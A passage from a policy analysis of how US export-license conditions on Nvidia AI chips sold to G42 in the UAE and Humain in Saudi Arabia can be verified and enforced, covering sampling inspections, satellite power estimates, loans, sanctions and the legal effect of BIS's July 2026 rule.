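A missing chip may be away for repair, so a gap in the count does not prove diversion. If about 158 GPUs failed each year, as the supercomputing study's rate suggests, and each was away for a month before its replacement arrived, about 13 would be absent on any given day. A check of 300 chips would find one missing for this reason roughly 11 percent of the time.

Even a modest sample could deter a company that values its access to chips. If G42 sold 35 GPUs, it would gain about $1 million but face a 26 percent chance of being caught at each visit, which is a bad risk for a company that hopes to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. The sample deters theft by insiders less well, because an employee who stole the same 35 GPUs would keep the money and might not care about the company's next license.

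### What a full count leaves out

Chips rented over the network stay in their racks, so counting them does not reveal remote use. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of about 200 GB300 GPUs. If 200 GPUs had left G42's building, a random check of 300 of the 35,000 would have an 82 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If G42 had instead rented those 200 to a Chinese customer, even a check of all 35,000 would find nothing. Sacks's argument about heavy racks therefore addresses smuggling but not remote use.

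An end-use check can cover more than the number of chips. A favorable rating means that the company is complying fully with its license. If G42's license restricts its customers, an officer would have to check customer contracts, login records and data on how the machines had been used, as well as count the chips, to give that rating properly. G42 should have much of this material, given the customer screening and monitoring that Semafor described.

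G42's proposed monitoring system could give inspectors more information about who uses the chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, an undated page, describes G42 as "piloting" the system and says that it tracks every workload on the cluster. An officer could choose 50 jobs at random from that record, ask G42 which customer ran each one, and look up who owned those customers.

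The same sampling arithmetic applies to computing jobs as to chips. But G42 itself would supply the list of jobs, and an investigator may need months to find the real owner of a single customer.

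## What people outside government can check

Journalists, researchers and officials from other countries do not have the license and shipping papers that US officers can use. They have to rely on company announcements, satellite photos, and documents published by lenders, courts and auditors. This evidence is fairly good for checking buildings but poor for checking the chips inside them and who uses those chips.

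### Announcements of deliveries

The clearest public sign that either company received chips is a LinkedIn post by Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reports that he wrote on December 29, 2025, that the company's first shipment had arrived. He described the contents as "the latest state-of-the-art NVIDIA AI GPU chips", which could mean several products and any quantity.

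The shipment arrived 40 days after the Commerce Department announced the approvals. If it came under the November license, Humain either met the conditions for a first delivery within that time or had none to meet.

Humain's other announcements mostly describe plans rather than deliveries. In May 2025, NVIDIA said the first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. Hancock (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, that the two companies announced a plan in October 2026 for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. The plan would start in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027.

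Together, the two plans total 45,000 chips, more than the November cap. The second plan may include some of the first 18,000 chips, and BIS can issue further licenses, so the higher total isn't evidence of a breach. Humain's target of 600,000 chips covers three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

Some chips in Saudi Arabia are in use. Middle East AI News reports that Humain has launched a cloud service on Nvidia's HGX B300 systems, and that Humain puts use of the cluster at over 90 percent. An outsider can't convert that percentage into a number of chips without knowing the size of the cluster. The HGX B300 systems use the same generation of GPU as the GB300 but a different server design, so someone counting only GB300 racks would miss them. Humain also runs AMD chips for customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's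 *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

G42 does not appear to have announced a delivery under its November license. In its press release about the approval, G42 described a move "from planning into execution" and named projects the chips would support. In February 2026 it was unclear whether suppliers had sent G42 more than the 35,000 chips, before or after the approval, according to the article that MEXC reposted. The total number of chips delivered to each company is not publicly known.

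### Construction in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

G42's best-known site is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster it is building for OpenAI on the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, announced on December 8, 2026, that it had finished the first two buildings, which together have 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Khazna was about to begin commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before normal operation.

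If G42 received chips much earlier in 2026, they were therefore probably in another data center or in storage. One possible location, a 100 MW data center in the smaller emirate of Ajman, was also unfinished. Khazna was still preparing to deliver it, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

The Iran war has made later phases in the UAE harder to predict. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt project (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The new plan replaces the single campus with smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area, according to a summary of the Reuters report (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). This may protect the chips from missiles, but it would give outsiders more places to find and watch.

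Humain's data centers are already spread across several sites. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported that the company had begun construction in Riyadh and Dammam. The trade publication MEED has since covered two more projects in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

| Site | Announced capacity | Latest public status |
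|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | Construction finished and commissioning about to begin, December 2026 |
| Ajman, UAE | 100 MW | Close to delivery, December 2026 |
| Humain, Riyadh and Dammam | 100 MW each | Under construction in 2025, with launch planned for early 2026 |
| Humain, Al-Saad facility in Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender, October 2026 |
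| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | First 100 MW of a planned 1.5 gigawatts | Under construction, September 2026 |

Humain also holds 211 plots of land across Saudi Arabia for future data centers, according to *Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development* (Oladimeji, 2026). A tender or a cleared plot is good evidence that Humain intends to build, but not that any chips are there.

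### Satellite images and independent trackers

Researchers can check some of these claims from above. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. In a sharp enough image, its staff can count the cooling units and the fans on each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they convert this into power for the computers:

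IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers came to 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when Epoch mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for the building. Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

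The evidence on Stargate UAE is weaker. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, 2026, relies on a single high-resolution image from November 2025, when both buildings were partly complete. It lists current computing capacity as zero and projects 200 MW for December 2026. Khazna's announcement fits that projection, but the image is too old to confirm that the buildings are finished. Epoch also lists G42 only as the "likely" owner of the chips.

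The Iran war has made new satellite images of the Gulf harder to get. Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land daily, began delaying its pictures of the region in March 2026 and began withholding them indefinitely in April. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the company told customers the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to voluntarily withhold pictures of the area. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the restricted area included the Gulf states, which include the home countries of G42 and Humain.

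Researchers had other sources of satellite images. Journalists bought high-resolution images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and used free ones from the European Copernicus satellites. The free images can show land clearing and new buildings, but they aren't sharp enough to count cooling fans.

Public directories have become less useful too. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives the location only as near Abu Dhabi and has no capacity figure from OpenAI. Data Center Map now shows addresses and coordinates in some countries only to paying subscribers. Baxtel's *Riyadh Data Center Market* also withholds locations in its region, including that of the one Humain facility it lists in Riyadh.

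Even without a war, trackers miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of working capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. One such site could hold the whole November allotment of either G42 or Humain.

### From 35,000 GPUs to megawatts

Power gives outsiders their best way to estimate quantity. Lenovo, which sells the 72-GPU GB300 rack, puts its power use at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. If the approvals count each GPU as one GB300, a full allotment of 35,000 fills about 486 racks and needs:

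486 racks × 135 kilowatts = about 66 MW

Epoch multiplies the servers' power by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment in the building. For sites that don't belong to a very large tech company such as Google or Amazon, it usually multiplies the result by another 1.4 to allow for cooling and electrical losses at peak load. The table gives the result for both readings of "GB300".

| | One GB300 means one GPU | One GB300 means a two-GPU superchip |
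|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| Racks | 486 | 972 |
| Power for the racks | 66 MW | 131 MW |
| Power for all computing equipment | 75 MW | 150 MW |
| Power for the whole facility | 105 MW | 209 MW |

The first reading is more likely. In Epoch's experience, industry sources that count chips in these racks usually mean GPUs. RCR Wireless also describes Humain's first 18,000 GB300s as 18,000 GPUs.

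The first two buildings of Stargate UAE have a reported 200 MW of computing capacity. G42's allotment would use 37 percent of that on the first reading and 75 percent on the second, so the chips would fit in either case. This is consistent with compliance, but the reported capacity would be the same if G42 had sold some of the chips or never received them.

At full load, the two buildings could run about 94,000 GPUs in GB300 racks, far more than 35,000. But a full site wouldn't prove a breach, because some of the chips could belong to Oracle, a project partner with its own export approvals, and because G42 has been able to receive chips without an individual license since July 2026.

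Satellite estimates of a site's power also have a large margin of error. If an estimate of 200 MW were off by a factor of up to 1.4 either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 143 to 280 MW, enough for roughly 67,000 to 131,000 GPUs. The difference between those two GPU counts is almost twice G42's allotment. Losing 350 chips, 1 percent of the allotment, would reduce power demand by only about 0.75 MW.

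Power is more useful for estimating the maximum number of GPUs a service can run. Humain plans about 35 MW for its cloud service by mid-2027. If that figure covers only computing equipment, it could power around 16,000 GPUs in GB300 racks. A claim that the service was running all 35,000 licensed GPUs on that power would then be false, although Humain could be using the rest elsewhere.

Companies often don't say whether their megawatt figures cover only computing equipment or the whole facility. By the same method, the 27,000 GPUs in Humain's October plan would need 58 MW for computing equipment or 81 MW for the whole facility. The announced 84 MW is close to the second figure, so Humain may have included cooling, or it may plan to use newer chips that need more power. An analyst who guessed wrong about what the figure covers could be off by nearly half.

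### Company accounts, loans and trade figures

A company that sells shares or bonds to the public normally has to describe its finances and main risks. G42 and Humain have mostly avoided this because they raise money from governments and private investors. In September 2026, Humain was preparing for a possible stock market listing but had set no date or size for it, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A prospectus could reveal how much computing equipment Humain owns, who its largest customers are, and how badly the loss of an export license would hurt it.

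Suppliers' financial accounts are less helpful because listed chipmakers and server companies usually group their sales by region, product line or large customer. Sales under a single license can easily go unnoticed in those totals.

Reports on loans can be more specific. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain signed financing deals worth up to $667 million with Infra, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reported that up to $293.3 million of this is for GPUs with about 25 MW of computing load, and the rest is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt.

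At the power use of a GB300 rack, 25 MW would run about 11,700 GPUs. If the loan paid for all of them, they would cost around $25,000 each. That is close to the $28,600 per GPU implied by Reuters' valuation and far from the $14,300 implied if each GB300 were a superchip. The comparison is rough because Humain may be buying other systems or paying part of the price itself. The loan also finances a purchase and doesn't show that any chips were delivered.

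Trade statistics cover goods that have shipped. The US Census Bureau publishes monthly exports by product and destination, and a billion dollars' worth of servers arriving in Saudi Arabia would probably stand out. But the figures are not broken down by buyer, and the product codes group AI servers with ordinary ones. Servers assembled in Taiwan or Mexico may appear in those countries' export figures instead.

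Microsoft also imports servers into the UAE, so if server imports rose by $3 billion in a quarter, an outsider could not tell how much belonged to G42. A rise in server exports from the UAE to Asia would be a more useful warning sign, although it could reflect Dubai's ordinary reexport trade. The detailed filings that could settle such questions are confidential.

### Court cases and government audits

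A criminal case can reveal far more than any of these sources, because prosecutors may describe serial numbers, false invoices, shell companies and messages between the people involved. If the US charged someone with selling G42's chips, the indictment might give outsiders their first reliable account of how the site's controls worked and failed.

Court records cover only the violations that investigators have found and prosecutors have chosen to pursue in public, and investigations may stay secret for years. The lack of a public case against G42 or Humain is therefore only weak evidence that the company has complied.

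The Inspector General's audit on Russia and Belarus disclosed successful checks as well as failures, without publishing the license files. The Inspector General or the Government Accountability Office could do a similar audit of AI chip exports to the Gulf, which could establish whether officers had visited the sites and whether BIS had read the companies' reports.

### What can be checked, term by term

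The table lists the kinds of conditions the licenses could contain. A condition is "checkable" if an outsider could confirm or refute a claim of compliance from public evidence, and "partly checkable" if public evidence can only rule out some answers. If a condition is "not checkable", outsiders have to trust the companies or BIS.

| Term | Who holds the evidence | What trace is public | Verdict |
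|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | BIS, exporters, G42 and Humain | The announced cap, company plans, loans and estimates of power | Partly checkable |
| Location | BIS, G42 and Humain; Nvidia for chips enrolled in its monitoring tool | Named sites, tenders and satellite images of buildings | Partly checkable |
| Staff access | G42, Humain and their contractors | G42's description of its controls and press reports | Not checkable |
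| Customer identity | The data center operator and the customers | Customers that either side chooses to name | Partly checkable |
| Remote use | The data center operator | Occasional figures on how busy a cluster is | Not checkable |
| Reporting | BIS, exporters, G42 and Humain | Commerce's statement that reporting requirements exist | Not checkable |
| Inspection | BIS, US embassies, G42 and Humain | Totals for BIS checks worldwide | Not checkable |

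None of the seven is fully checkable, and customer identity is barely "partly checkable". OpenAI is the announced user of Stargate UAE, and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce is an early customer of Humain's cloud, so a researcher can look into both. But Humain's October plan includes 50 MW, more than half of the planned capacity, for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A smaller customer that wanted to hide could avoid publicity.

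The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. They could also help monitor these licenses, mainly by showing location and giving a rough limit on quantity. Sharper images would not help with the other five rows, because the evidence for those is in logs, contracts and government files.

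### Disclosures that would change the verdicts

The most useful step would be for BIS to publish a short yearly statement on each company. It could give the number of chips delivered, the number of end-use checks and their ratings, and whether all the required reports arrived on time. Outsiders who trust BIS could then largely check the conditions on quantity, reporting and inspection. The Secretary of Commerce already has the power to release such figures.

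BIS could protect its methods by publishing the figures several months late and leaving out the dates of visits. A count of inspections would be informative even without the findings. Congress and the public could ask why BIS had made no visits in two years, for example, or who had kept the officers out if it had made six visits and rated two unverified.

G42 and Humain could publish summaries of independent audits of their controls on staff access. Large cloud companies already do this with SOC 3 reports, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls without disclosing the details. Such a report on G42's RTE would be much stronger evidence than G42's own description if it named the auditor, the sites and the period it covered.

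Checking remote use would require a more specific test. An auditor could sample computing jobs, as an officer might on a visit, and publish the share that it could not trace to a customer and its owners. The company could also disclose how much of its computing power went to customers with headquarters or parent companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. These figures could still be false, but the auditor would have signed them, and BIS could compare them with the company's confidential reports.

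## What legally binds G42 and Humain, and what a breach could cost

Suppose G42 had accepted a duty to report every six months and then missed a report. BIS would first have to establish whether the license put that duty on G42 or on the exporter. If the duty was G42's, the exporter's written notice or a signed acknowledgment would help prove that G42 knew about it.

Even if BIS wrote no special conditions, G42 could not resell or transfer the chips unless the exporter had asked for permission in its application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Can you provide some examples of conditions that were included on licenses*. The secret terms matter most for duties that an ordinary license leaves out, such as customer checks, regular reports and visits.

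### The sanctions for a breach

The Bureau of Industry and Security's quickest response is to suspend or revoke the license, which it can do without notice. Under Part 750, it can also stop a shipment at any stage and order goods in transit to be returned or unloaded. Revocation has much less effect on chips that have arrived, because they would still be in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh and Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switch.

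BIS could make those racks harder to maintain. As Morgan Lewis explains, General Prohibition 10 forbids acts related to a controlled item by anyone who knows of a past, present or future violation involving it. A server maker that knew G42 had broken the rules might therefore have to stop repairing the affected machines. Even without repairs, most of the cluster would still work several years later, because at the failure rate in the supercomputing study, a site with 35,000 GPUs would lose about 158 a year.

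The Export Control Reform Act, as passed in 2018, set the maximum civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a rack of 72 GPUs worth about $2.1 million, that would be about $4.1 million. For a willful violation, the act allowed a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. After a conviction, the Secretary of Commerce can bar the offender from applying for any license for up to 10 years.

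BIS can also blacklist a foreign company by adding it to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a license to send the company any goods the listing covers, and BIS can announce that it will usually deny those licenses. Adding a company to the list is an administrative decision, so BIS does not have to prove a crime in court.

| Sanction | Effect on a US exporter | Effect on G42 or Humain |
|---|---|---|
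| Suspension or revocation | Loses the sale | Loses chips that have not arrived, but keeps those already installed |
| Civil fine | Easy to collect | Harder to collect, unless the company has assets in the United States |
| Prosecution | Executives and records are within reach | Depends on travel, extradition or the host government's help |
| Entity List | Loses a customer | Loses most access to controlled US goods |
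| Refusal of later licenses | Loses future sales | Severe for Humain, but limited for G42 while it can buy without a license |

### Which sanctions reach a state-backed company

Fines and prison are mainly a risk for the exporter. If US prosecutors charged a Humain employee in Riyadh, they would need the Saudi government to hand the employee over, or would have to wait for the employee to travel. They could charge the company itself, but state ownership would complicate the case. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal prosecution, but it left open whether older common-law rules might. Politics could be a bigger obstacle than the law, because G42's chairman is the national security adviser of the UAE, which the United States calls a Major Defense Partner.

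Fines against G42 and Humain will become easier to collect as the companies invest in the United States, because a US court could seize their assets there if they refused to pay. Humain plans American data centers, and under the reported draft of the UAE deal, G42 would have to build a data center in the United States for each one it built at home.

Blacklisting the companies or refusing to supply them requires no arrest or help from a foreign government, so these are the most credible threats to both. G42 announced its divestment from China a month after a House committee asked for export controls on it, which is some evidence for this, though Microsoft's coming investment gave G42 another reason to divest.

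### What future supply is worth

Each company stands to lose many more future chips than it was approved to buy in November. The table uses the $28,600 per GPU implied by Reuters' valuation and assumes that each "chip" is one GPU. The second row comes from Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg report that G42 would get a fifth of more than a million chips.

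| Possible supply | Chips | Rough value | 35,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole UAE, each year | 500,000 | $14.3 billion | 7% |
| G42, total under the deal | at least 200,000 | $5.7 billion | at most 17.5% |
| G42, each year | 100,000 | $2.9 billion | 35% |
| Humain, average per year of its three-year target | 200,000 | $5.7 billion | 17.5% |

G42's November allotment equals less than four weeks of the UAE's total allowance. The Humain row overstates what BIS controls because it includes chips for sites in the United States.

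The companies' long-term plans depend even more on Washington. According to an analysis in Lawfare, each gigawatt of G42's planned capacity needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which only the United States could provide at the time. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reports that Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. If a facility with a full allotment of 35,000 GPUs needs 105 megawatts, using 1.9 gigawatts would take about 18 allotments.

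A company with plans like these would be foolish to risk its chip supply by selling a few racks to China for several million dollars. But the threat to cut off supply is too severe for small breaches, since BIS is unlikely to end a multi-billion-dollar program over a late report. Delaying the next license by a few months is a more believable punishment.

Washington also uses its leverage over chip sales for purposes other than security. Commerce reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If the United States holds back chips to obtain investment, a company may conclude that investing more would protect its supply better than improving its security.

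### How the July 2026 rule changed G42's position

BIS's rule for the UAE took effect on July 10, 2026, and was published in the Federal Register four days later. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) and added it to A:5, a favored group that includes many US allies. The UAE's place in D:4 had been the technical reason G42's chips needed a license.

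Under BIS's usual enforcement policy, that alone would have let any ordinary company in the UAE buy GB300s without a license. BIS prevented this by still requiring a license for AI chips going to the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on a new approved-entity list.

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | Further terms |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
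| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | No | Authorization expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | Includes their subsidiaries and has no expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies | Yes | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

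Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, highlights the rule's sentence on MGX.

The entry for G42 sets no maximum number of chips and does not mention the RTE, the common operating picture, reports or inspections. It also names no sites, unlike the listings BIS planned under its 2024 data center program, because BIS left the address column blank. BIS expects the whole rule to save about 50 license applications a year, each of which would have given it a chance to attach conditions.

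The list behind G42's exemption explicitly covers the subsidiaries of the American companies on it, but not G42's, and it does not name Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centers. The purchaser and any intermediary do not have to be on the list, but the law firm Skadden, in a memo republished by Conventus Law, warns exporters to check every end user. An exporter should therefore ask BIS before sending chips to Khazna as the final recipient or end user.

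The phrase "all end users" could also cover cloud customers who rent G42's chips, in which case G42 could serve only companies on the list. BIS probably did not mean this, since it has long held that renting out computing power is not an export.

A company applies to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, a written answer about how the rules apply to it. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if it is approved, begins adding it to the list. BIS considers each company's ability to comply and its track record, along with US national security and foreign policy.

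The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review an ordinary license application, have no stated role in this process. Commerce could therefore approve G42 again without formally consulting the Pentagon, where some officials had doubted that G42 had broken with China.

### Whether the November conditions still bind G42

What legally binds G42 and Humain depends mainly on section 750.7(i) of the EAR, "Terminating license conditions". If goods shipped under a license later become eligible for shipment without one, the exporter and any foreign buyer that agreed to the license's conditions are "no longer bound by these conditions". This release covers conditions that would not apply to a shipment that doesn't require a license. It does not excuse earlier violations, and the goods remain subject to the rest of the EAR.

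Suppose G42 received 1,000 GB300s in the spring of 2026 under a license that required it to report every six months. Since July 10, an exporter has been able to send G42 another 1,000 without a license or a reporting requirement. On a plain reading of section 750.7(i), G42 no longer has to report on the first 1,000 either. Any duty to admit inspectors or reject certain customers would also end if it came only from the license. BIS could still punish G42 for missing a report due in June.

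The Bureau of Industry and Security's *SNAP-R FAQs* apply the section broadly in another setting, the Validated End-User program. If a change to the US control list removes the license requirement for a product, the program's conditions also stop applying to a company's "ongoing use" of the products it already has. This is strong evidence that the section can end duties that continue after delivery, such as customer screening.

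There are several arguments that G42 is still bound:

- **The exemption belongs to the buyer.** Section 750.7(i) refers to items that no longer need a license, but a GB300 still needs one for most buyers in the UAE. BIS could argue that the section applies only when it frees a product for a whole destination. Its FAQ describes a change of that kind.
- **BIS left the main text alone.** The law firm Covington notes that BIS rewrote the license requirement for the less powerful ".b" chips but not the one for ".a" chips, which include the GB300. For those, the exemption comes from the new list and BIS's explanation of it. But the list itself is part of the regulations, and it says that G42 may receive such chips "license-free", so this argument seems weak.
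- **The license may name other companies.** If Khazna or another unlisted company was an end user under the November license, its chips might not qualify for the exemption.
- **Some promises may exist outside the license.** Section 750.7(i) ends license conditions. It does not cancel an agreement between governments, a supplier's contract or a separate promise from G42 to BIS.

Microsoft described its 2024 investment in G42 as backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, and the deal gave Microsoft audit rights over how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft could keep using such rights after an export license condition ended. The two governments had also agreed on security requirements for G42 by March 2026, and the UAE might expect the company to follow them even then.

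The November conditions probably stopped binding G42 under US export law on July 10. Just Security similarly concludes that G42 can now buy chips without the earlier security conditions, and that the licenses limiting Chinese remote access no longer apply. But BIS does not appear to have said publicly how section 750.7(i) applies to G42, and outsiders cannot rule out a separate agreement that preserves some of the terms.

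The conditions may never have covered most of G42's chips. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached the company before the July rule. Any chips that arrived later could have come without a license. If the first batch was 5,000 GPUs, for example, the November conditions would have applied to only a seventh of the allotment, and for a few months at most.

### The rules that still apply

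G42 remains subject to rules that do not depend on a license condition, most importantly the end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the EAR. The July rule explicitly keeps the Part 744 rules in force for entities on the approved-entity list. For instance, if BIS put G42 on the Entity List, suppliers would need a license despite the July exemption.

The headquarters test for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries still applies to shipments. A supplier also needs a license if it knows that the chips will be used to train AI models for such a company and that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Since November 2026, section 744.24 has separately limited large-scale remote access by Chinese companies. This limit replaces part of what G42's license may have required.

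G42 needs a license to transfer the chips to an unlisted company in the UAE. The November 2026 rule restored license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster. If G42 wanted to move spare GB300s to a data center of its own in Malaysia, it would therefore have to apply for a license. Rules against conspiracy, evasion and helping someone else commit a violation still apply.

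These rules keep most of the ban on diversion but much less of the supervision that a license can provide. G42 must not send chips to a Chinese lab, but the July rule does not require it to report regularly on where its chips are. BIS can still ask for an end-use check, but if the inspection clause has ended, a refusal would no longer breach it.

After the November rule, an exporter relying on G42's own exemption would need to check how the current text connects the approved-entity list to the restored license requirements. The license requirement for ".a" chips sent to the UAE relied on wording from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS has now rescinded most of that rule. Morrison Foerster's summary of the main changes does not mention removing G42 or Core42 from the list.

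Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, argues that the new arrangement improves security, and called some commentary on the decision inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The rule partly supports his position. It directs license-free chips to a short list of known companies, and G42 has to satisfy the US government again within nine months to stay on it. A company preparing for that review has a good reason to maintain its controls voluntarily. Morgan Lewis expects the security programs that UAE companies built for earlier authorizations to shape what US officials expect from others.

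However, expectations are harder to enforce than conditions, which weakens this argument. If G42 stopped vetting its cleaners, BIS could count that against the company in April but might not be able to call it a violation. BIS also has fewer moderate punishments. It could previously delay G42's next license, but now it would have to amend the list or wait for the exemption to expire.

### The April 2027 deadline and G42's ownership

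Under the regulation, the authorization for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice. BIS writes in its introduction to the rule that if the companies fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply through the advisory-opinion process to keep their status.

These two statements do not fully agree. The introduction implies that G42 could keep its exemption without applying if it had become American. The regulation does not mention nationality, and as worded, the exemption would still expire if BIS did nothing. G42 would be wise to get written notice from BIS even if it had met the expectation.

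BIS also does not define a "U.S. company". The term could mean a company that is incorporated in the United States, headquartered there, or mostly owned by Americans. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets it as "U.S.-headquartered". Emirati officials reportedly made a stronger promise, that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security.

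The choice would affect how much control Washington gained. G42 could incorporate a company in Delaware within days while its owners and managers stayed in Abu Dhabi. That company would still be subject to Part 744, which limits what "U.S. persons", including companies organized under US law, may do to support certain military and intelligence uses abroad. Moving the headquarters would put more executives and records within reach of US courts. Selling a majority stake would change who appointed the directors, but the data centers would still be in the UAE and subject to its law.

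On September 3, 2026, 财联社's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reported that G42 had held exploratory talks with investors about raising billions of dollars. The next day, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and its representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. No sale appears to have been announced by early December.

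BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and it could use the same procedure to remove a company from the list, even an American one. American ownership would therefore give G42 a better claim to stay on the list, but no right to do so. TNW goes too far in arguing that American ownership would be the only arrangement that did not need renewing and would turn G42's license into a "property right".

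A sale could also require exporters to replace the November licenses, if they were still using them. Part 750 treats a change in the ownership of a company named on a license as a material change that calls for a new application. A new American company would need its own place on the approved-entity list, unless BIS accepted it as the same business.

If the exemption expired without a replacement, exporters would again need a license to send G42 chips. BIS could then attach new conditions, and could refuse to license more chips unless G42 also applied those conditions to the chips it already had. Section 750.7(i) has no provision for reinstating old conditions, so G42 could argue that chips delivered earlier remained free of them until it agreed to new terms.

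### Humain still needs licenses

The July rule did not help Humain because it changed only the UAE's entries. Saudi Arabia remained in Country Group D:4, and the November 2026 rule confirmed the license requirement for that group. Section 750.7(i) therefore does not release Humain from its conditions, and if Humain breaches them, it could still lose its current license and be denied the next one.

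The license requirement depends on the chips' destination, so it also covers American companies in Saudi Arabia. xAI can receive GB300s in Abu Dhabi without a license, but an exporter needs one to send the same chips to xAI's planned data center with Humain in Saudi Arabia. When BIS reviews those applications, it can set conditions on the building, its operator and its customers.

It is unclear whether BIS has issued Humain further licenses since November 2025 or changed the terms of the first approval. Humain would need at least one more license if the GPUs in its October 2026 plan are in addition to the 18,000 planned for its first phase.

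Saudi Arabia will probably ask for the treatment the UAE received, as Just Security predicts. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become a template for other partners. If BIS wrote a similar list for Saudi Arabia, it would be just as unclear whether Humain's existing conditions had ended. BIS could prevent that with one sentence in the new rule stating that conditions on chips already delivered remain in force.

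## How Congress and analysts judged enforceability

BIS issues export licenses, but Congress writes the law behind them, funds BIS and can demand the agency's files. From May 2025 on, members of Congress wrote a great deal about AI chips in the Gulf, but most of it concerned the wider UAE deal or the July 2026 rule, and very little concerned how BIS would enforce the conditions it set for G42 and Humain in November 2025.

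### Objections before the approvals

On May 19, 2025, three days after the UAE published its framework with Washington, eight Senate Democrats (2025) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to reconsider the deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The senators included Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, and Chuck Schumer, the minority leader. They wrote that both countries had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built relationships with Chinese military universities. They argued that the Chinese military could gain access to data centers in the Gulf and train AI models there.

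Their second objection was economic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out until the end of 2025, so large Gulf orders would make American start-ups wait longer for them. License conditions could address the first objection but not the second, because a chip sold to the Gulf is unavailable to American companies however well it is guarded.

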